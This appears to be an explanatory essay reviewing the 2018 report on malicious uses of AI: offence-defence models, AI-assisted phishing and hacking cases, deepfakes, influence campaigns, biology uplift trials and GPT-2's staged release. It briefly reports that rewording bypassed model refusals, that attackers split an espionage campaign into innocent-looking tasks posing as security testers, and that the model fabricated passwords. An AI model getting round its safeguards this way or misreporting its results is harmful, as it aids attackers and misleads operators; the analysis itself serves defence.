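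These subjects are hard to separate from malicious use in practice. A race between well-meaning companies can make attacks easier, because a developer in a hurry may release a system with flaws that an attacker can exploit. Accidents and attacks can also have the same technical cause. A self-driving car might misread a stop sign because someone altered it or because mud covered part of it, and the report covers only the first case. The report lists badly designed goals among the vulnerabilities of AI, and these were also a central concern of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents. The exclusions make sense for a report about attackers, but they would be a poor way to divide engineering work, since one repair may prevent both accidents and attacks.

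### Attack and defence after five years

Brundage and colleagues also considered what would happen once attackers and defenders had both adapted. Their "medium term" began at least five years after publication, when attackers would commonly use AI and defenders would commonly prepare for it, but both would still need people. They thought confident prediction was impossible, because the outcome depended on technical progress and on decisions nobody had yet made, but they offered several hypotheses.

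The Malicious Use Report says well-resourced organisations will probably gain protection first. A large company or government department can pay for a defence and tell its staff to use it, and it has a strong reason to do so because it has a lot to lose. So if defences keep pace with attacks, the targets where an attack would be most catastrophic, such as facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction, should be among the least likely to be attacked successfully.

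Most potential victims, such as individuals, small businesses, poorer states and companies that are slow to adopt technology, cannot build their own defences. They need protection that comes with the products they already use, either because a regulator requires it or because someone supplies it cheaply. Large technology companies are the most likely suppliers, but relying on them gives them more data and power. Non-profits can sometimes provide an alternative, as Mozilla did with its Firefox web browser.

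Cheap defences may still go unused if whoever must pay for them bears only part of the harm from an attack. When criminals steal a company's customer records, much of the harm falls on the customers, who cannot improve the company's security themselves. The company therefore has less reason to spend money on security than if it bore the full loss. Brundage and colleagues thought such cases might need regulation. They were more optimistic about defences that required little coordination and suited existing incentives.

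The Malicious Use Report also argues that people would be much harder to secure against manipulation than machines against hacking. Its direct argument is short, noting only that even cybersecurity experts fall for well-targeted messages, but other passages help support the claim. Most people know about fraudulent investments and scam emails, yet criminals still find victims. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers, but it cannot do the same for human judgement. However, many computers never receive the fix, and spam filters protect people from a great deal of fraud.

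Brundage and colleagues expected governments to favour whichever methods of attack were hardest to defend against, so governments are likely to use manipulation too if it proves the hardest to stop. The researchers feared that without much better ways to identify and punish attackers, a constant low or medium level of attacks would gradually damage trust within and between societies.

### Later theory on offence and defence

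The 2018 report acknowledged that the properties that make attacks cheap and scalable also make defences cheap and scalable. It did not work out which side gains more as attack and defence both expand. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) tried to answer this question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, using *offence-defence balance* to mean the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Both had co-written the 2018 report, so their article develops its ideas further and does not test them independently.

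One of their models concerns a software program with *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, while the defender separately finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*, as long as neither side has found them all.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, but later helps the defender, who eventually finds them all.

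Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and identified four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain for the attacker to exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

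The 2018 framework needs qualifying, because although scalability expands what attackers can do, enough of it may eventually favour defenders. This does not hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could ever surround itself with enough defensive missiles to block every path, since the missiles would get in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides would therefore keep helping the attacker. They considered full coverage more plausible for defensive drone swarms, but far from certain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises a similar problem in biology, where even a very capable AI model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped to design.

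The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders keep investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions whether organisations with outdated defences will keep investing. If the defender in the example still finds only 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 100, usable flaws rise from nine to 90. The 2018 report describes small businesses and individuals in a similar position, and the example supports the prediction that stronger organisations would be safer sooner.

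Research on AI and hacking has not settled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted in an October update that an attacker needs only one serious flaw, but often has to complete several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. In contests between AI systems, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant difference between attack and defence when defenders also had to keep their services running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treated the best way to shift the balance towards defence as an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that asking which side is ahead is very useful, since the aim is to help defenders either way.

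Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to future work, but their conditions suggest a more precise reason why people may be harder to protect than machines. A repair can close a software flaw completely. Training makes a person less likely to fall for a message but doesn't eliminate the risk, and the attacker can try again with a different story. If a well-trained employee falls for one message in 100, and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could therefore keep sending more messages and the defender could keep adding training, but the defender would never reach full coverage. A filter that blocks most messages before anyone reads them would improve the defender's odds, because much of the defence would then depend on software that its maker can repair.

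## How the 2018 forecasts have held up

The 2018 report is hard to grade because it contains few firm predictions. The five-year limit that Brundage and colleagues set applied to what people could build, not to what attackers would do with it. They also warned that some of their scenarios might not be technically possible in that time. A scenario that nobody has carried out is therefore not a failed forecast.

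Brundage and colleagues did make some firm forecasts. They thought attackers would probably start using machine learning soon, if they had not already. They expected cyberattacks to become more numerous, larger and more varied if no one prepared for them. They also expected physical attacks to outpace defences in the near term. The five-year forecast period ended in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the strong evidence comes from after that date.

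The report also cited a survey of people at Black Hat, a large computer security conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Cylance, a company that sold AI-based security software, ran the survey. The 12 months ended in 2018 without a well-documented case. The respondents may still have been right, because victims can rarely tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system produced an attack. Brundage and colleagues gave the same warning when they wrote that they knew of no publicly documented example of attackers using AI.

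At least one critic made the opposite forecast. Gizmodo quoted Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, who saw no substantial AI risk in the digital world for at least five years. He was roughly right about the timing, but one of his reasons was that criminals could not afford to develop AI. They did not need to, because some companies began renting out capable models cheaply and others gave them away.

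### Phishing experiments

Researchers have tested spear phishing, the 2018 report's main example, more directly than most of the report's other concerns. In 2021, within the five years the report covered, a team from Singapore's Government Technology Agency presented an early test at the Black Hat security conference. The team said it had sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues, and that more of them had clicked on links in the messages written with AI than in those written by people.

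The most useful later experiment is in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, from late 2024. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and three co-authors recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. Their software searched the web for each target, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. They counted a click on the email's link as a success.

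| Email | Personalisation | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | A different email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | A different email for each person | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues noted that studies from a year earlier had found AI needed human help to match experts. The models' safety training offered little protection because simple rewording got around refusals and the models never refused to research a target.

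The equal 54% click rates are imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could be anywhere between about a third and three quarters. The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and they expected targeted marketing emails, both of which probably raised the click rates. The click rates also don't show how many people would have gone on to hand over a password or money.

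More realistic experiments are difficult to run ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* instead asked people to rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study, asked its 25 targets which text messages they thought they would click on. Such answers are weaker evidence than actual clicks.

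Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a defence against phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, recognised about 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 10%, which would make a filter unusable in an ordinary inbox.

The experiments support the 2018 report's argument that software can tailor messages as well as skilled people can. They don't measure how much real phishing now uses software to tailor messages.

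### From experiments to real intrusions

Little public evidence of AI-assisted hacking had appeared before February 2023. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study by the security company Trend Micro, Europol and a United Nations crime institute, still consisted in large part of predictions about how criminals might use AI. In January 2023 the security company Check Point found people on criminal forums showing off malicious programs they had made with ChatGPT, but most of the programs were simple.

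In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first malicious programs it had seen that queried a language model while running. They could request new code from the model during an attack, which makes them harder to recognise than programs with fixed code.

In the same month, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes fabricated results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check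 its output. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had not released the technical details they needed to confirm the account.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first *zero-day exploit* that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. This one let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login check on a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and told the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the role of AI from textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score in the code, which are good but not conclusive evidence.

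By November, some operations ran without human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises Google's findings about an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent. When the makers of popular web applications announced a fix, the system compared the old and new code to find the flaw, then wrote and launched an exploit. Comments in its files were in Russian, and the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

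On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an openly available AI tool for testing security, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and others. In a separate case, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, AI agents took over a cloud computing account, then planned and ran a campaign to steal passwords, all in under six hours.

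Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, so it does not show how much of the increase came from AI. Google also observed that attackers still used the same basic methods, relying on stolen passwords and outdated software, but AI let them work faster and try more targets. So far the evidence fits the 2018 forecast of growth in existing threats better than the forecast of entirely new ones.

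### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders use the same tools. In October 2026, security researchers auditing code with OpenAI and Google models discovered two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, The Next Web reported that month. Attackers could use the flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, to run their own code on a server without logging in, but none were known to have done so before the researchers found them.

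The PHP team scheduled emergency fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the news leaked before then. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, described fears that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Some attempts came before the fixes. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quoted Amazon's security team, which had traced one to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded the first suspicious request to its decoy servers about 16 hours before the release. But OffSeq saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first two days, and its decoys were built so that no attack could succeed. By 26 October attackers had broken into another researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation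 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The case resembles the start of the 2018 report's "WannaLaugh" scenario, in which well-resourced organisations use AI to find flaws before criminals do, but it has not ended the same way. It is hard to say whether the emergency was exaggerated, because the rush to update may be the reason so little happened. OffSeq listed fixes for PHP versions back to 7.4, but the flaws went back to 5.4, released in 2012. Owners of neglected websites, who therefore had the most updating to do, were probably the least likely to do it, like the owners of old phones in the scenario.

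### Drones and other physical attacks

Drones have become far more important in war and terrorism since 2018, but people still control most of them. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives exploded near a speech by Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Islamic State and Hamas had used piloted drones before the 2018 report came out. None of these attacks needed AI beyond the ordinary software that keeps a drone stable.

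Autonomy in weapons is harder to document. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating soldiers in 2020. The Kargu-2 can attack without a link to its operator, but the panel did not establish whether the drones had selected targets autonomously or killed anyone.

The war in Ukraine gives a clearer reason to use AI, because jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone near the end of a flight. Some drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer themselves the rest of the way. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80%, compared with 10 to 20% for others. A person usually still picks the target, so these drones are less autonomous than the swarms and the assassin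 robot in the 2018 report.

Brundage and colleagues were right that cheap drones would outpace affordable defences, particularly for ordinary towns and infrastructure. AI has contributed less to this than they feared. Police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, a use of AI that the 2018 report had not described.

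### Fake voices, fake videos and elections

Criminals imitated voices within the 2018 report's five-year window. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 because he believed he was talking to his boss at the German parent company. The insurer blamed AI voice imitation, though nobody published the recording. The report also suggested that an AI might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which every other participant was fake.

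Political fakes have been less successful. In March 2022, a crude video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, and he denied it almost immediately. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden still won. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, reported that year that it had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, but no clear sign that the interference had changed a result.

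Fraud may be easier than deceiving a whole electorate because a thief has to convince only one person for an hour or so. A fake aimed at an electorate also reaches journalists and opponents, who have strong reasons to expose it.

### Influence campaigns

OpenAI, Google and others have found many covert campaigns that used AI, but most reached few people. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian operation that published news-style videos with an AI presenter. Its main X account had 172 followers, and its most shared post had four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that the press or other users had spread them further.

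Later campaigns were more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a supposed think tank in Israel with copied academic work and a ranking of countries by "sovereignty" that favored Russia. That campaign too seems to have reached a relatively small audience. Google reported in May 2026 that AI had not given such campaigns any breakthrough ability, although one pro-Russian operation had probably cloned the voices of real journalists.

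In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an exception, a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a research centre whose local employees did not know who they were working for. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, its highest rating yet for an operation it had disrupted. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create the campaign's content.

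This fits what Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told the American public broadcaster KQED in 2024. He said that AI helps with volume and translation, but a campaign still has to put its material in front of people in a credible way. The Russians in Latin America seem to have solved that problem by using real employees and a respectable-looking institution. The 2018 report emphasized the cost of producing propaganda more than the difficulty of finding an audience for it.

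### Surveillance

The report's warning about state surveillance was accurate, but part of what it described was already happening. In February 2018, the month the report came out, Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a data platform that flagged people for investigation. In 2019 the organisation reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform. Officials used the app to record details such as unusual electricity use, and the platform helped them decide whom to question or detain. This closely resembles Avinash's arrest in the report's scenario, although the platform relied heavily on simple rules and on data that officials entered by hand.

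Language models have since attracted similar interest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. The request suggests what some officials wanted, but it isn't evidence that anyone built the system.

### What companies can see

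Much of the evidence since 2023 comes from the companies whose products the attackers used. These companies have information nobody else has, including the requests, so they can establish that a group used a model and what the group asked for.

AI companies' reports of misuse cannot measure how common it is, because each company sees only its own service and attackers move between several. OpenAI found one group asking ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and linked another operation to one that Anthropic had exposed. The exploit_agent server used some models running on local machines, which no AI company monitors. A rise in reported cases may also mean that a company has hired more investigators.

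AI companies cannot always see what happens after a conversation with their models ends. Google saw propagandists ask for articles and other material but did not find that material in circulation. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and sometimes have a stake in them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described Chinese campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, and presented them as attacks on a foundation of American technological leadership. In the same passage, OpenAI acknowledged that one of the campaigns had exploited existing local concerns and had shown no meaningful reach beyond its own activity.

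### What the 2018 report underweighted

The largest omission was the general-purpose language model. Brundage and colleagues discussed chatbots, automatically written text and AI services rented over the internet, but as separate developments. They did not foresee that people could use one cheap product to write phishing emails, translate them, fix malicious code and keep a victim talking. A scam centre in Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT for romance scams, investment scams and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such a product was hard to predict in February 2018, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model.

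The 2018 report's treatment of sexual deepfakes is harder to excuse. These videos were already spreading while the report was being written, but it covered them in one paragraph, mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and did not discuss the harm to the women in them. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% as pornography made without consent. The early victims were mostly celebrities, but simpler tools soon made private people targets too. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had made fake nude pictures of them. This abuse has probably been the most widespread harm from deepfakes, and it did not fit easily into the report's three domains.

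The 2018 report's scenarios also left out biology, although the report drew on the field for lessons about publishing dangerous research. Two studies from February 2026 give different impressions of the risk. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

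Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

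The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a useful effect. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. People with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and those who stayed for the whole study were more likely to grow cells successfully (80% against 63%). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but its results were also compatible with no improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

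Hong and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. However, the researchers did not test experienced biologists, who could probably make better use of the models' advice, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast or concern in 2018 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI attack within 12 months (survey) | No well-documented case by the deadline | Unconfirmed |
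| Attackers soon use AI for hacking | Little by February 2023; espionage in 2025 and unattended exploits in 2026 | Right, but slower than "soon" suggests |
| Tailored phishing becomes cheap | Small test in 2021; AI matched experts in 2024 | Supported by experiments; real-world share unknown |
| AI-found flaws cause a global outbreak | PHP flaws fixed in 2026 before any reported mass attack | Has not happened |
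| Drones outpace defences | Widespread use, mostly with human pilots; some self-guidance in Ukraine | Right about drones, early about AI |
| Fake voices and videos deceive people | €220,000 fraud in 2019; $25 million fraud in 2024 | Right for fraud; effect on elections unproven |
| Automated propaganda shifts opinion | Many campaigns since 2023, mostly with small audiences | Use confirmed; large effects unproven |
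| States automate surveillance | Xinjiang platform documented in 2018 and 2019 | Right, but already under way |

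## The 2018 recommendations and the question of open publication

Brundage and colleagues kept their advice general on purpose. They wanted to point out ideas worth investigating, and worried that very specific proposals would turn out not to be viable. They made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
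2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The AI community should look for good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt the ones that fit.
4. The community should bring more people into the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

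The first two recommendations are meant to break the cycle that worried people at the Oxford workshop, in which ill-informed rules and researchers' silence about misuse reinforce each other. Policymakers and researchers both have to change, because officials need researchers who are willing to advise them, and researchers are more likely to discuss misuse if they don't expect a clumsy ban in response. The first recommendation therefore includes the condition that policymakers should not impede research unless the benefits of doing so are likely to justify it.

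Brundage and colleagues saw past government efforts to control exports of encryption and network security tools as clumsy regulation that had produced poor results. AI resembles encryption in that it consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses, so governments might apply the same controls to it by default. The researchers advised governments to avoid such controls or to adopt them very cautiously.

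The four priority research areas are more specific, though they consist mostly of questions. The area on computer security includes red teaming, secure hardware and confidential reporting of flaws in AI systems. The area on responsibility includes education, ethical standards and protection for whistleblowers. The area on technical and policy solutions includes privacy tools, monitoring of computing hardware and possible new laws, such as one requiring machines to identify themselves as machines online. The remaining area, openness, caused the most argument because it raised doubts about open publication, which most AI researchers valued.

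### Three alternatives to full publication

A research group can choose how much to publish, from a vague description of its work, to an outline of the algorithm, to working code, to a fully trained model with instructions. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. Sharing less makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and legitimate uses. Brundage and colleagues suggested three ways to manage this trade-off, and stressed that they were proposing them for study.

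One idea was *risk assessment before publication*. Researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. Computer security researchers already do something similar when they demonstrate that a flaw exists without publishing a complete working attack. The report's example of a risky capability was software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was then planning to offer as a service. There was still an argument for publishing it, because security researchers could use it to test defences.

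Holding back a few results might do little harm to science, but if the practice became common, the field would need institutions to manage it. Brundage and colleagues imagined a body that would delay publication until safeguards were ready, while making sure that researchers still got credit for being first. They also asked whether such measures were premature, since nobody yet knew which research mattered most for security.

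Another was *central access licensing*, in which a provider keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet. The provider can forbid harmful uses in its terms, limit how fast each customer can use the service, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. This arrangement could also make mass attacks less profitable. In the earlier phishing example, if fees and limits raised the cost of a software-tailored message from 5 cents to $1, the break-even value of a victim would rise from $1 to $20.

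Central access has weaknesses too. A customer may be able to copy much of a model's ability by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. Well-meaning researchers can't examine the model's internal workings. The provider also becomes powerful, and its staff could misuse the system or build in behaviour hidden from customers. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, but the report set it aside as a systemic problem outside its scope.

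The third proposal was *sharing among vetted groups*. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through private associations. A similar group could share dangerous AI capabilities, such as automated hacking tools, among members that had good security and agreed to random inspections by other members or an outside agency. Members would publish a capability if they found no harm in wider release. A hacking tool could help members find and fix flaws before criminals had the tool. But somebody would have to choose the members, and organisations outside the group would have to trust that choice.

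Brundage and colleagues warned that a company could abuse any of these arrangements by citing the risk of misuse to justify more secrecy than the danger required, for instance when "the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They said that anyone who adopted new restrictions should explain the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. This is a sensible safeguard, although a company could publish a good reason while withholding another.

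### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI put some of these ideas into practice a year later with GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

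OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced on 14 February 2019 that the company would withhold the full model, its training data and its training code, and release only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it announced that it would release larger versions in steps and share the unreleased versions privately with selected partners.

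| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse; text only slightly more credible than before |

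Four institutions studied the models for OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the output.

Readers in the Cornell study gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result is weaker evidence of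 what the model could do unaided.

The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that misuse was possible. In practice, OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of anyone doing it.

That finding is limited because OpenAI did most of its monitoring before it released the full model, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Criminals may have stayed away because of the delay, or because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth their time. There is no comparison case to show which explanation is right.

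Machine-written text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this rate too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 social media posts are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 genuine ones, so about five in every six flagged posts are genuine.

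Other groups were meanwhile building similar models. NVIDIA trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and withheld the larger versions of its own text generator, Grover. But in August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of OpenAI's model that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI still withheld its full model until November because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

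According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the episode that the staged release and the partnerships had helped it anticipate misuse and were both worth repeating. Peter Eckersley, who had co-written the 2018 report, also called the episode a useful experiment, but Cohen told the magazine that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures. All three had a stake in how the episode was judged. OpenAI and Eckersley mainly valued the process as a precedent, while Cohen was talking about its effect on defence.

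### Whether the 2018 report led to the decision

OpenAI's announcements do not give the 2018 report as a reason. Neither the text of the February post nor the updates of May, August and November name it. The February post quotes the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of the company's principles in which OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. The post also mentions debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, explained the choice to a congressional committee as a way to introduce a technology slowly while watching how people used it, and he did not cite the report either.

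The personal connections are much stronger. Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 report and signed the February announcement. Two more of the 2018 authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) treated the 2018 report as the best guide to OpenAI's thinking and wrote that Brundage was heavily involved in the decision.

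The partnerships also resemble the proposal for vetted sharing, which OpenAI had singled out in its February 2018 announcement of the report. But the company had been working on its internal policies for two years by then, so the report and the GPT-2 decision may both have come from the same discussions inside OpenAI. The report probably influenced the decision through people who worked on both, but the documents do not show that OpenAI would have acted differently without it.

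### The argument over withholding models

Many academics who worked on language reacted badly to the February announcement. GPT-2 was largely an enlarged version of an earlier model, and some suspected OpenAI of using secrecy to attract publicity. Critics also objected that researchers who can't obtain a model can't properly check its maker's results, study its faults or build on it.

OpenAI's partnerships partly addressed this, and the company also published about 250,000 text samples from each version for others to study. But OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University study, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

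Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated how much protection the delay offered. He guessed that training GPT-2 would take 80 graphics processors about a month. A rented machine with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour, so ten machines would cost about $50,000 for the month, or perhaps $100,000 after mistakes. A team could instead buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000. Howard therefore expected replication to take at least a couple of months. The Brown graduates took about six months and spent roughly $50,000, in line with his first estimate.

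A foreign government that wanted to interfere in an election could easily pay $100,000, but most of the people who might defend against it could not. Without the model, those people would find it harder to understand the danger or build tools to detect it. Howard thought this was a serious drawback of withholding the model, but releasing a dangerous capability without warning also seemed wrong to him, because nobody could prepare. He did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

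*The Gradient*'s "OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model" defended OpenAI more firmly. Some critics had pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. The article replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media to find out what was true.

Much of this disagreement depends on which attackers matter most. Brundage and colleagues had already conceded that limiting access would not stop well-funded attackers, who could steal the code, but thought it could reduce the risk from less capable ones. On that view, a $100,000 barrier would not stop an intelligence agency but would be quite effective against an ordinary fraudster until someone else released an equivalent model for free.

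The comparison with computer security is also limited, because a delay there gives the maker time to repair the flaw, and GPT-2 could not be repaired in that way. The value of a delay depends on what people can do with the time, and with GPT-2 they could do only a little. The nine months produced some research, an imperfect detector and a debate about publication, which the Partnership on AI and several research conferences continued in their own work on publication norms.

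OpenAI's later conduct is a better test of the warning about commercial secrecy. The company explained why it initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, and published it within the year. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method in its technical report, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". OpenAI was candid about the commercial reason, but outsiders could not tell how much secrecy would have been justified on safety grounds alone. This was the problem the 2018 report had described.

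### Hosted models and open weights

Central access has since become normal for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest public models on their own or rented computers and sell access to them. This gives the companies the control that the 2018 report described, and without it they could not have reported banning hackers and propagandists. Charging for access is also good business, so they had reason to choose this arrangement even without a security argument.

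The main alternative is to publish a model's *weights*, which are largely the same as its parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the *open-weight* model privately, adapt it, and remove its safety training. The developer can't take it back or see how people use it.

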